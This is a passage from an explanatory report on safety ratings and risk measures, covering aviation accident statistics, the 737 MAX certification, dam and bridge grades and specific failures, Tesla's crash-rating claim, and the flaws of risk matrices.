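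Japan is now looking for a way to keep both uses. Its utilities report core damage frequencies between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 per year, with hazards such as earthquakes and tsunamis contributing between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10 billion. Its plants have met much tougher requirements since 2011, but no record could confirm a frequency of once in 10 billion years, which is more than twice the age of the Earth. A goal of 1 in 10,000 would not require these utilities to improve. Zheng and colleagues therefore propose that the regulator set health objectives as an absolute upper limit, while each utility commits to a target below its own current estimate and resets it every ten years. Utilities would then have to keep improving, but they could make their targets easier by starting from a pessimistic estimate. The regulator would need to check the PRAs closely, and at present it mostly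 offers general comments on them.

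## What can aviation accident rates show, and when?

The world's airlines make nearly 40 million flights a year, so evidence about their safety builds up much faster than evidence about the safety of reactors. But fatal accidents are now so rare that one crash can change a whole year's figures, and two measures of safety can move in opposite directions in the same year.

### What to count and what to divide by

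The table compares figures from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, with those from the International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2026), which represents airlines.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents per million flights (ICAO) | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Accidents per million flights (IATA) | 1.42 | 1.32 |
| Fatal accidents (ICAO) | 10 | 4 |
| Fatal accidents (IATA) | 7 | 8 |
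| Deaths per billion passengers (ICAO) | 65 | 78 |
| Fatality risk per million flights (IATA) | 0.06 | 0.17 |

ICAO counts accidents on scheduled flights, while IATA also includes unscheduled flights and leaves out accidents with only minor damage. IATA's threshold for damage is $1 million or a tenth of the aircraft's value, whichever is lower. IATA has not adjusted the $1 million for inflation since 2005, so milder accidents now count and its figures understate how much safety has improved.

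Deaths rose in 2025 mainly because of one crash. An Air India Boeing 787 crashed after takeoff from Ahmedabad in June, killing 260 of the 387 people in ICAO's total, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Without it, the rate would have been about 26 deaths per billion passengers instead of 78. Such swings are normal. Deaths had also quadrupled in 2024, from 72 to 296, according to ICAO (2025).

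IATA calculates "fatality risk" by adding up the share of people on board who died in each accident, then dividing the total by the number of flights. A crash with no survivors counts as 1, and a crash that kills a tenth of those on board counts as 0.1. The seven fatal accidents in 2024 added up to about 2.3, and the eight in 2025 added up to about 6.6.

In *Measure for Measure*, Barnett (2007) compared nine safety statistics and preferred a passenger's risk of death per flight. A count of deaths depends on how full the aircraft was, and a count of fatal accidents gives an accident with one death the same weight as one with 300. For US domestic airlines from 1987 to 2006, the yearly rate of fatal accidents per flight had a correlation of only 0.41 with a passenger's risk of death per flight. For all accidents, the correlation was −0.18, so years with more accidents per flight tended to have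 a slightly lower risk of death.

The choice of denominator matters just as much. Suppose two airlines each make a million flights and have one crash with no survivors. The first airline's flights are each 500 kilometres long, and the second's are 5,000. A passenger boarding a flight on either airline faces the same one-in-a-million risk of dying in a crash, but the second airline looks ten times safer per kilometre.

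Barnett argues for measuring risk per flight because most of the danger comes near the ground. Of 15 fatal accidents on US domestic jets between 1987 and 2006, only one began at cruising altitude. Flying from Montreal to Vancouver with two stops is therefore about three times as risky as flying nonstop, though the distance is nearly the same.

The airline industry prefers to count deaths per kilometre, according to Traveller's *Air travel safety*, and this measure makes fast transport look safer. An undated table reproduced in Learning from Dogs' *How safe is flying?* gives 0.05 deaths per billion kilometres for air travel and 0.6 for rail. Per billion hours, the figures are 30.8 for air and 30 for rail. The data are too old to show today's risks, but they show that a twelvefold advantage per kilometre can disappear when deaths are counted per hour.

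By most measures, flying has become much safer over longer periods. IATA puts the rate at one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights for 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million for 2021–2025. Even with five years of flights worldwide, the later figure is based on only about 31 accidents, so chance alone leaves a 95 percent interval from one per 3.9 million flights to one per 8.2 million.

### The one-in-a-billion target

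A regulator has to judge a new aircraft before it has any accident record. American and European rules require any failure that would be catastrophic to be "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. Sassofia (2024), a training company, explains that nobody expects such a failure to happen in the working life of all aircraft of one type.

The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the figure from a goal of less than one accident per 10 million hours from failures of an aircraft's systems. If a large aircraft has about 100 potential failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that total, or one per billion hours. The target therefore applies to each type of failure, not to the aircraft as a whole.

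Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, apply this limit to a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. One type of failure at the limit would have about a 10 percent chance of happening at least once. If all 100 types were exactly at the limit, the fleet could expect about ten failures.

This number is a forecast, unlike an accident rate. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) defines it as the predicted number of failures over the life of all aircraft of a type, divided by their expected flying hours. Engineers estimate it with methods such as the fault trees used for reactors.

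### Why testing cannot confirm the target

A simple rule gives the most that a clean record can prove. If a failure has probability *p* on each trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives approximately

p = 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95 percent upper bound on a failure rate is about 3/n after *n* trials without a failure. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise take a run of successful operations as proof of safety. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a complication can rule out only complication rates above about 3 percent.

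An aircraft maker would need about 3 billion failure-free hours to show by testing alone that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours. A single machine running continuously would take about 340,000 years to log those hours. All the world's airlines would take about 39 years if flights average two hours, and the design would be obsolete by then.

NASA's Butler and Finelli made this argument about flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered an even stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. One copy of such a system would run for 1.14 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

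Fixing faults during testing doesn't solve the problem, because testers tend to find the frequent faults first, so each later repair takes longer and improves the software less. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. They also show that an observer who starts with no view about a program's reliability, and then sees it run for 1,000 hours without a failure, should give only even odds that it will run another 1,000 without one.

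Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output most versions agree on. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But programmers make similar mistakes, especially on difficult inputs. If joint failures happen once in 100,000 hours, a year-long test still has a 92 percent chance of showing none. An engineer who assumed independence would then think the system over 300 times safer than it is. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment with 27 versions of one program and a million test inputs, in which versions failed together far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

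These limits can change. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that cheap computers now allow far more simulated testing, although the main doubt is then whether the simulation and the checks on its results are correct. They also reject the idea that their argument set a fixed limit on what anyone can demonstrate.

In practice, regulators accept software partly because its makers followed strict development practices. Supporters say it would be pointless to demand a demonstration nobody can give. Littlewood and Strigini reply that there is little hard evidence of how much these practices reduce failures. Aviation's record suggests that the whole system of design, training and maintenance works well, but it doesn't show that any particular new design meets the target.

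### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX, a new version of an aircraft that airlines had flown for half a century, entered service in May 2017. No commercial passenger jet had a fatal crash anywhere in the world that year. In October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia, and in March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed near Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people.

Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. It relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes, false readings from that sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

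In its safety assessment, Boeing had classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two levels below catastrophic, which allowed it to happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours. Boeing based this classification on the assumption that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within a few seconds. It had tested the unwanted movement in a simulator, but without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

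That assumption about pilots mattered more than any data on the sensor. Suppose a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours. If one crew in 10,000 fails to recover, the fatal failure rate is one in a billion hours. If one crew in 100 fails, the rate is one in 10 million hours, or 100 times the limit. The lower classification also let Boeing depend on a single sensor. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), the guidance in force when the agency approved the MAX, said no single failure should prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely.

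The MAX had two fatal crashes in roughly 500,000 flights before regulators grounded it, or about four per million flights. With so few crashes, this estimate is very rough, and the 95 percent interval runs from about 0.5 to 14 per million. Even the lower end is above the industry's 2012–2016 average of 0.29 per million.

At that average rate, an aircraft type would have a 0.9 percent chance of two or more fatal crashes in half a million flights. This is strong evidence against the MAX, but it is weaker than it looks because people calculated the MAX's rate after it had crashed. If ten equally safe types each made half a million flights, the chance that at least one would have two or more fatal crashes is about 9 percent.

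The Lion Air crash alone would not have shown that the MAX was worse than average, because the upper end of the confidence interval for a single event is 220 times the lower end. Half a million flights without a crash would not have shown that the MAX was safe either, because the upper bound on its rate would still have been six fatal crashes per million flights, about 20 times the industry average. The MAX would have needed 10.5 million flights without a fatal crash to show that it was at least as safe as the average. That would have taken 23 years at the 8,600 flights a week it was making when it was grounded.

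Investigators learned much more from the details of the first 737 MAX crash than from its effect on the accident rate. Within weeks, flight recorder data pointed to the angle-of-attack sensor and to MCAS, the flight-control software. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX would have about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. It still left the plane in service, relying on a warning to pilots while Boeing revised the software. After the second crash, other countries grounded the plane first, and the FAA followed when tracking data and wreckage showed similarities between the two flights.

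Congress responded in 2020 with a law that affected how manufacturers document their assumptions. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, issued in 2024, emphasises that manufacturers should clearly record failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them. These records make a doubtful assumption easier to find, but someone still has to question it.

### Learning before a crash

Because crashes are rare, airlines and regulators rely heavily on events that could have ended worse. In December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly avoided crashing. They told their own company, but no system existed to pass the warning to TWA.

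The United States then created the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send reports to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. Airlines also analyse recordings from routine flights for patterns that pilots may not notice or mention, such as approaches that are too fast or too steep.

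Shared reports can reveal a growing danger before anyone dies from it. IATA's database shows a 193 percent rise between 2023 and 2025 in reported cases of GPS spoofing, in which false signals give an aircraft the wrong position. Better reporting could account for some of the increase, but airlines can start training crews for the problem without knowing the exact rate.

Under international rules, the purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent more accidents, not to assign blame or liability. People are more willing to explain a mistake when the explanation won't be used against them. But IATA found that countries had completed only 63 percent of the required reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023, and African countries only 19 percent.

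The MAX shows how a poor report can endanger later flights. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft and MCAS pushed its nose down repeatedly. With help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, they switched off the motor that moved the tail and landed safely. Their report left out a continuous stall warning and the step that had saved them, so the next crew took off without that information.

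Incident reports are a poor basis for ranking airlines. Barnett found that among major US airlines from 1990 to 1996, those with more nonfatal accidents tended to have fewer passenger deaths. An airline that encourages its staff to report everything will also seem to have more problems than one whose staff keep quiet. If a regulator turned the number of reports into a public grade, it would reward airlines for reporting less.

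### Why airlines don't get stars

Regulators usually decide whether an airline may fly and publish few grades beyond that. Accident records would give them little basis for finer grades. An airline that makes 500,000 flights a year at the current world average would have a fatal accident about once in 11 years. An airline with four times that fatal accident rate would still have a 70 percent chance of having no fatal accidents in a year, and a 17 percent chance of having none in five years.

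Under the rule of three, an airline with 100,000 flights and no fatal accidents has an upper bound of 30 fatal accidents per million flights, while one with 10 million flights and no fatal accidents has a bound of 0.3. The hundredfold difference reflects only how much they have flown, so it doesn't show which airline is safer. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that using the rule for comparisons can produce incoherent assessments.

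Barnett notes that attempts to build a composite aviation safety index, like the Dow Jones, also failed, and argues that nobody could justify the weights. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) handles a similar problem with AI agents by leaving safety out of its overall score, because an average could hide rare but catastrophic failures.

IATA's operational safety audit is the closest thing to an industry-wide mark. In 2025, airlines on its registry had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. The audit may make airlines safer, but those that pass it may also have newer aircraft, more money and stricter regulators at home. The comparison is less clear for deaths. IATA's members, which must all be on the registry if the audit can cover them, had a higher fatality risk than the industry in 2024 but less than half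 the industry's risk in 2025.

The FAA publishes a simple grade for countries. Category 1 means a country's aviation authority meets ICAO's standards for overseeing its airlines, and Category 2 means it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones. Mexico was in Category 2 from May 2021 to September 2023. ICAO audits similar abilities in more detail and gives percentage scores, which averaged 69 percent worldwide in 2025.

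The FAA can defend this grade more easily than a ranking of airlines, because inspectors can check directly whether a country has adequate laws, enough qualified staff and regular inspections. They don't have to wait for crashes. But the grade applies to the country's regulator, so a well-run airline can come from a Category 2 country.

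## Why do dams and bridges get separate grades for consequences and condition?

Individual dams and bridges, like individual airlines, fail too rarely to be graded on their accident records, so engineers grade what they can inspect or map. An American dam can have both a hazard classification, which describes how bad the consequences of a failure would be, and a condition rating, which describes its physical state. The two grades call for different responses. A cracked dam needs repairs, while a dam above a town needs strict design standards and an evacuation plan even if it is sound.

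### The two grades for dams

FEMA defines three hazard classes. The counts below come from RecallCheck's *Dam Safety Data*, a tally of the US Army Corps of Engineers' National Inventory of Dams.

| Hazard class | Deaths if the dam fails | Other losses | Dams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None expected | Small, mostly to the owner | 60,340 |
| Significant | None expected | Damage to property or the environment, or loss of essential services | 11,361 |
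| High | At least one probable | Likely, but not required for this class | 16,901 |
| Undetermined or not rated | | | 4,026 |

To choose a class, engineers consider failures in both normal weather and floods, and count only the harm that a failure would add to any flood already under way. They leave out the occasional hiker or angler. They also make no allowance for evacuation, because FEMA does not want emergency plans to substitute for a well-built dam. The top class covers everything from a dam whose failure would probably kill one person to a dam whose failure would kill thousands.

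The condition ratings come from FEMA's *Condition Assessment as Used in the National Inventory of Dams*.

| Condition rating | Meaning | Dams |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory | No known deficiency, and acceptable performance expected even in the flood and earthquake that the rules require the dam to withstand | 13,006 |
| Fair | No known deficiency in normal operation, but a rare flood or earthquake might cause one | 12,550 |
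| Poor | A deficiency that matters in normal operation, or too little information to rule one out | 7,712 |
| Unsatisfactory | A deficiency that needs immediate or emergency work | 1,074 |
| None of these | | 58,286 |

About 63 percent of the 92,628 dams therefore have no condition rating in the inventory. Most of these unrated dams threaten few people. Among dams outside federal ownership, 77 percent of low-hazard dams had no rating, compared with 24 percent of high-hazard dams, according to *Dam Safety Overview and the Federal Role* (Normand, 2023). Focusing on high-hazard dams is a sensible use of scarce inspectors. The average state inspector is responsible for about 173 dams, according to the Association of State Dam Safety Officials' *Roadmap to Reducing Dam Safety Risks*.

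The missing ratings still distort the statistics. ASDSO reports that about 15 percent of high-hazard dams are in poor or unsatisfactory condition, but the total includes unrated dams, as though none had serious problems. In Normand's figures, the share is also 15 percent of all high-hazard dams, but 19 percent of rated ones.

Several federal agencies, including the Bureau of Reclamation, have switched to their own risk-based systems and stopped reporting condition ratings, so the condition of Reclamation's Hoover Dam is listed as "Not Available". Other gaps reflect poor oversight. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that condition information was missing or inaccurate for some dams built with help from the Department of Agriculture. Among the dams built with that help, 32 percent of the significant- and high-hazard ones still within their evaluated lives were overdue for inspection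 in August 2024.

### Why neither grade gives the risk

The next table compares two invented dams, one in good repair above a town and one close to failure above farmland.

| | Dam above a town | Dam above farmland |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard class | High | Significant |
| Condition rating | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Chance of failure each year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Deaths if it fails | 200 | 0 |
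| Damage if it fails | $1 billion | $1 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.02 | 0 |
| Expected damage per year | $100,000 | $50,000 |

An official who looked only at condition would worry about the farmland dam, which has a 40 percent chance of failing within ten years, although the town dam has twice the expected damage and all of the expected deaths. If the official looked only at the hazard class, they would concentrate on the town dam and neglect the farmland dam. A dam's hazard class and condition are similar to an AI system's capabilities and how far it pursues its intended goals.

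Even together, the two grades don't give the risk, because the condition ratings are ordinal and "satisfactory" has no stated failure rate. If the town dam's annual chance of failure were 1 in a million, it would still be a high-hazard dam in satisfactory condition, but its expected damage would be $1,000 a year, far less than the farmland dam's.

### How new houses change an old dam's grade

A dam's hazard rating can rise from low to high without any change to the dam itself. If a developer builds forty houses in the valley below, a failure that would once have flooded a pasture would probably kill somebody. Engineers call this hazard creep. John Roche, a Maryland dam regulator and president of the Association of State Dam Safety Officials, told the American Society of Civil Engineers that areas that were rural when a dam was built may now have schools and day cares.

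Normand reports that the number of high-hazard dams rose from 9,921 in 2000 to 14,934 in 2023. ASCE's *Dams*, part of the society's report card on American infrastructure, puts the increase since 2012 at 20 percent and attributes most of it to development downstream. FEMA's guidelines therefore call for reviewing each dam's class at least every five years.

The owner of a reclassified dam may have to enlarge its spillway (the channel that carries excess water past the dam), pay for more inspections and write an emergency plan. Dam regulators generally can't control what people build downstream, so an owner can face large costs because other people built houses there.

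Moving a dam to a higher hazard class can also lower its condition rating, even though that rating is supposed to describe the dam's physical state. To be rated satisfactory, a dam has to meet standards that become stricter as its hazard class rises. For example, a spillway big enough for a low-hazard dam may be too small for a high-hazard one, which must withstand a larger flood. The two grades are therefore less independent than they look. A drop from satisfactory to poor could mean that the dam has decayed, that stricter standards now apply, or that an engineer can't find the original design documents.

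A hazard class that is too low can leave people unprotected. In March 2019, an icy flood destroyed a hydropower dam in Nebraska, and one person died. The dam was not in the high-hazard class, so it had no formal emergency plan.

### The Army Corps' combined classes

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers operates about 740 dams and associated structures, according to *Maintaining the nation's infrastructure isn't sexy, but it's necessary for public safety* (Bauer, 2025). The Corps gives each dam an action class that combines the likelihood of failure with the consequences. The Corps (2014) describes five classes.

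| Class | Urgency | Which dams belong in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very high | Almost certain to fail within a few years without action, or very high combined risk |
| 2 | High | Too likely to fail for public safety, or high combined risk |
| 3 | Moderate | Moderate combined risk |
| 4 | Low | Low combined risk, but the dam may not meet all essential guidelines |
| 5 | Normal | Very low combined risk, and the dam meets all essential guidelines |

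The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers used to sort its dams into two groups, those it considered safe and those that needed work, so it had no formal way to treat a dam close to collapse differently from one with a modest defect. The five classes let it spend its repair budget on the worst dams first. According to its *Dam Safety Program*, the Corps began screening 671 dams and other structures in 2005, then drew up an investment plan for more than 300 dams with moderate to extremely high risk.

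A combined class is more useful than either separate grade for deciding which dam to deal with first, but less useful for deciding what to do about it. Suppose one dam has a 1 in 10 chance of failing each year and would kill one person, and another has a 1 in 10,000 chance and would kill 1,000. Both have an expected toll of 0.1 deaths a year, so they could end up in the same class. The first dam needs repairs. The second may already be in good condition, and people downstream might gain more from better warnings and evacuation routes. The Corps' engineers can see this difference in the underlying study, but someone who knows only the class can't.

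The class also leaves out floods that happen while the dam is working as designed. A full reservoir can back up into nearby homes, and a spillway can release enough water to flood people downstream. The Corps assesses this "non-breach" risk and tells people about it, but doesn't use it to set the class. In 2017, for example, Hurricane Harvey filled the reservoirs behind the Corps' Addicks and Barker dams in the Houston area to record levels. Both dams held, but thousands of homes flooded upstream and downstream of them.

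The class leaves this risk out because it is meant to show how urgently a dam needs attention, and repairing a dam wouldn't stop floods that it was never designed to hold. But a resident could easily assume that a class 5 dam means a low risk of flooding. The Corps warns against relying too heavily on numbers. It calls its decisions "risk-informed" instead of "risk-based" because the second term might suggest that simple calculations can settle questions of life and death.

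### How inspectors grade bridges

Bridge inspectors give separate ratings to the deck, which carries the traffic, the superstructure, which supports the deck, and the substructure, which supports both. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge* (2008) explains that the ratings run from 0 for a failed component to 9 for an excellent one, and compare a bridge with its condition when new.

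The lowest of the three ratings determines the summary grade. A bridge is good if its lowest rating is 7 or more, fair if 5 or 6, and poor if 4 or less. A bridge rated 8, 7 and 4 is therefore poor, even though its average is 6.3. This rule suits a structure that needs all its main components to stay up, because an excellent deck can't make up for a crumbling pier. But a bridge rated 8, 8 and 4 gets the same grade as one rated 4, 4 and 4. A worn deck also makes a bridge poor, although it is much less likely to cause a collapse than a badly corroded beam.

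The worst-component rule also applies only to these large components. A superstructure can have hundreds of beams, plates and joints, but it gets a single rating, which under federal guidance should describe its general condition. One badly decayed plate may therefore have little effect on the rating, even though on some bridges the loss of a single steel part can bring down a whole span.

Until 2012, federal funding depended on a different score, the sufficiency rating, which ran from 0 to 100.

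| Part of the score | Points |
|---|---|
| Structural adequacy and safety | Up to 55 |
| Suitability for modern traffic, such as lane width and clearance | Up to 30 |
| Importance to the public, based on traffic and the length of the detour | Up to 15 |
| Special reductions, for example for a very long detour | Minus up to 13 |

A bridge lost 25 points for a superstructure rated 4, so it would score 75 if it had no other fault. A structurally perfect bridge could lose all 30 points for narrow lanes and similar problems and score 70, which made it look worse than the bridge with the poor superstructure. Bridges also lost points for being important, so if two were in the same condition, the one with more traffic and a longer detour would score lower.

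These features made some sense in a score used to allocate money, because a narrow, busy bridge may well deserve replacement before a quiet one, but they made the score a bad guide to the chance of collapse. Deficient bridges that scored below 50 could qualify for federal replacement money, and those that scored up to 80 could qualify for rehabilitation money. The score lost its main purpose in 2012, when Congress abolished the separate bridge programme and moved its money into broader highway programmes. Federal rules now use the good, fair and poor grades. If poor bridges make up more than 10 percent of the bridge deck area on a state's part of the National Highway System for three years in a row, the state must set aside money to improve them.

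### What the grades were before four failures

| Structure | Grade beforehand | What caused the failure |
|---|---|---|
| I-35W bridge, Minneapolis, 2007 | Poor: deck 5, superstructure 4, substructure 6; sufficiency rating 50 | Connecting plates that were too thin from the start |
| Edenville Dam, Michigan, 2020 | High hazard, unsatisfactory condition | Wet, loose sand in the embankment lost its strength |
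| Fern Hollow Bridge, Pittsburgh, 2022 | Poor: superstructure 4 | A corroded steel plate in one leg |
| Francis Scott Key Bridge, Baltimore, 2024 | Fair | A container ship hit a pier |

Three of the four had a low condition grade, but this is weaker evidence for the ratings than it seems, because only at Fern Hollow was the low grade clearly due to the problem that caused the collapse.

The Fern Hollow Bridge fell into a park on January 28, 2022, with a bus and four cars on it, but nobody died. The NTSB concluded that corrosion caused a plate in the southwest leg to fail after the city repeatedly ignored inspectors' advice to maintain and repair the bridge. According to ENR's *NTSB Faults Maintenance, Inspection Oversight for Fern Hollow Bridge Collapse*, inspectors rated the superstructure 5 from 2005 to 2011 and then lowered the rating to 4.

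The grade was a warning, but it was too mild. PublicSource reports that photographs showed the corrosion getting worse over the years, and that investigators said the superstructure ratings had not reflected the bridge's true condition. According to TribLive's account of the findings, inspectors failed to clean off corrosion before measuring the steel underneath. They also failed to recommend a structural review of the legs.

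Bridges also have a load rating, a separate calculation of how much weight they can safely carry. That rating should have revealed the danger even if the condition rating did not. But the engineers who calculated it did not account for the asphalt's true thickness, which was nearly double the figure in the inspection reports. The bridge could not support the load it was rated for. More accurate ratings would have made the danger harder to ignore, though the city had already failed to act on years of written advice.

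The I-35W bridge collapsed into the Mississippi on August 1, 2007, killing 13 people and injuring 145. Its superstructure had been rated 4 since 1991, but the grade had not predicted the collapse. The NTSB (2008) found that corrosion, existing cracks and movement of the piers played no part in it.

The fault was in the gusset plates, the steel sheets that join the beams of a truss. The NTSB reported that some were roughly half as thick as they should have been, a mistake that dated from the original 1960s design. Later renovations made the bridge heavier, and on the day of the collapse a repair crew had parked equipment and piled sand and gravel on the main span. A rating that compares a bridge with its condition when new can't show that it was too weak from the start. Load ratings could have shown this weakness, but the NTSB found that engineers generally left gusset plates out of the calculations.

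A rating of 4 would not have singled out this bridge, because more than 70,000 American bridges were officially "structurally deficient" in 2007, and almost all of them stayed up. To find out how well the ratings predict collapse, a researcher would have to compare failure rates between ratings, counting all bridges and not only the famous failures.

Federal regulators revoked the Edenville dam's hydropower licence in 2018 after a long dispute with its owner, mainly because its spillways were too small for an extreme flood. The inventory listed its condition as unsatisfactory, although state officials who inspected it that autumn judged its structure to be fair. In May 2020, after days of heavy rain, part of the embankment gave way before the lake reached the top of the dam. Independent investigators concluded that loose, saturated sand inside the embankment had suddenly lost its strength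 and flowed like a liquid. The low grade was justified, but the small spillways that had most worried regulators were not the direct cause of the failure.

The flood overwhelmed the Sanford Dam downstream and damaged more than 2,500 homes and other structures. Under FEMA's guidelines, if one dam's failure would help to destroy another, the first dam's hazard class must be at least as high as the second's.

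Edenville was a high-hazard dam, meaning that its failure would probably kill somebody, but nobody died when it failed. About 11,000 people left in time, and ASCE credits an earlier emergency exercise with helping keep the evacuation orderly. The hazard class is deliberately assigned without allowing for evacuation, so the absence of deaths doesn't show that it was wrong.

On March 26, 2024, the container ship *Dali* lost power and hit one of the main piers of the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed within seconds, killing six members of a road crew. Its condition rating of "fair" may have been accurate, since decay had nothing to do with the collapse.

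Engineers could have estimated this danger with a method published by the association of state highway officials. It uses the number and size of passing ships, the layout of the channel and the strength of the piers to estimate how often a ship will bring a bridge down. For a critical bridge, the acceptable limit is once in 10,000 years, the same frequency as the NRC's benchmark for core damage. After the collapse, the NTSB found that the Key Bridge's risk had been almost 30 times that limit, or about 1 in 350 a year. Maryland's bridge authority had never done the calculation. Repairing every worn part of the bridge could have raised its grade from fair to good without making a ship less likely to hit it.

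## How do people read and misread safety grades?

Even an accurate grade can mislead someone who misunderstands what it means. A homeowner may hear that a dam is "high hazard" and think it is about to fail, and an investor may assume that an A means the same for a city as for a company. Sellers can also encourage buyers to read too much into a good grade.

### Tesla and the "safest" five-star car

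On October 7, 2018, Tesla said on its blog that the Model 3 had the lowest probability of injury of any vehicle NHTSA had ever tested. The car had five stars overall and for frontal crashes, side crashes and rollover, but so did the Ford Mustang, Honda Accord and Toyota Camry (Claims Journal, 2018). Tesla therefore based its claim on the injury probability behind the star ratings.

That number is the overall relative risk, which must be below 0.67 for five stars. The Model 3 scored 0.38, the lowest since the current system began in 2011, according to The Drive's *NHTSA Wants Tesla to Stop Telling Customers ‘Misleading’ Safety Information*. Multiplying 0.38 by the agency's 15 percent baseline gives 5.7 percent, which is consistent with the injury probability of just under 6 percent reported in Fox Business' *Tesla Model 3*.

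The agency soon responded with *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issues statement*, which explains that it draws no distinctions above five stars, so no five-star car is the "safest". On October 17 the agency's chief counsel told Tesla to stop making the claim. He also referred the matter to the Federal Trade Commission, according to the Los Angeles Times (2019).

The main objection was that Tesla had ranked the Model 3 ahead of much heavier SUVs, ignoring the 250-pound limit on the weight difference between compared vehicles. NHTSA's *Government 5-Star Safety Ratings for Motor Vehicles Advertising and Communication Usage Guidelines* apply that limit to advertisements and require compared vehicles to have the same body style. They also forbid the word "safest" and fractions of a star. In 2013 Tesla had equated the Model S's score with 5.4 stars.

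Tesla replied that its statements were neither untrue nor misleading. It said 40 percent of cars now had five stars, so buyers needed help telling those cars apart, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Tesla calls Model 3 the safest car ever tested* (2019). Its lawyers added that the Model 3 had the lowest figure among nearly 1,000 vehicles and weighed within 250 pounds of the average, as Leftlane News' *Docs reveal NHTSA's criticism of Tesla Model 3 safety claims* reports.

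Tesla was right that cars with the same star rating can have really different test results. A car that scores 0.66, a combined risk of 9.9 percent, gets the same five stars as the Model 3. But Tesla's claim covered every vehicle, and a car of average weight is not comparable with a much heavier one. The rollover part of the score is also not a probability of injury.

The best result among 1,000 vehicles is probably also partly luck, since even nearly identical cars can get different results, as the Chevrolet Citation crashes showed. Kahane's study of older cars found no significant advantage for cars with exceptional scores over those with average ones.

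### How a risk matrix can reverse two risks

A risk matrix is a coloured grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Organisations use these grids to assess risk in areas from highway projects to terrorism. Here is a simple one for a warehouse.

| Chance each year | Damage under $100,000 | $100,000 to $1 million | Over $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | Yellow | Red | Red |
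| 10% to 50% | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Under 10% | Green | Green | Yellow |

The manager uses it to grade four hazards.

| Hazard | Chance each year | Damage | Expected yearly loss | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water leak | 60% | $110,000 | $66,000 | Red |
| Fire | 6% | $1,200,000 | $72,000 | Yellow |
| Flood | 9% | $900,000 | $81,000 | Green |
| Theft | 12% | $120,000 | $14,400 | Yellow |

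The grid gives theft a worse colour than flooding, although theft's expected loss is less than a fifth as large. Theft's likelihood is just inside the middle band, while flooding's is just below it. Both fall in the same damage band, so the colours don't reflect how much more damage a flood does.

The grid ranks the leak, the fire and the flood in reverse order, so it gets every pairwise comparison wrong, while tossing a coin for each pair would get half right on average. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, warns that matrices can be "worse than useless" when the more likely hazards are the less severe ones, which is common because small accidents usually happen more often than disasters. Cox also calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 percent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

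Better colouring can prevent the worst mistakes. Cox worked out conditions for this, and Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) discusses them for non-specialists. If the flood's square were yellow, every red hazard in this grid would have a higher expected loss than every green one. But yellow would then include both a 0.1 percent chance of losing $200,000 and a 9 percent chance of losing $1 billion.

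Two people can also give the same hazard different colours. Suppose a fire has a 6 percent chance of happening and usually costs $50,000, but occasionally $5 million. An assessor who enters the usual cost rates it green, and one who enters the worst case rates it yellow.

Supporters value the matrix mainly as a way to organise a discussion. The risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018) accepts that matrices have many limitations but argues that they keep a workshop on track, and that the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating. This is a good defence of matrices for workshop participants, but an executive who later sees only the colours doesn't get the benefit of the discussion.

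### Did restaurant grades prevent illness?

Cox noted that little research had tested whether risk matrices improve decisions. Researchers have studied restaurant hygiene grades much more. In January 1998, after a television report on dirty kitchens, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a grade card to display in the window. An inspection score of 90 or more earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. Restaurants that scored below 70 got a card showing their numerical score.

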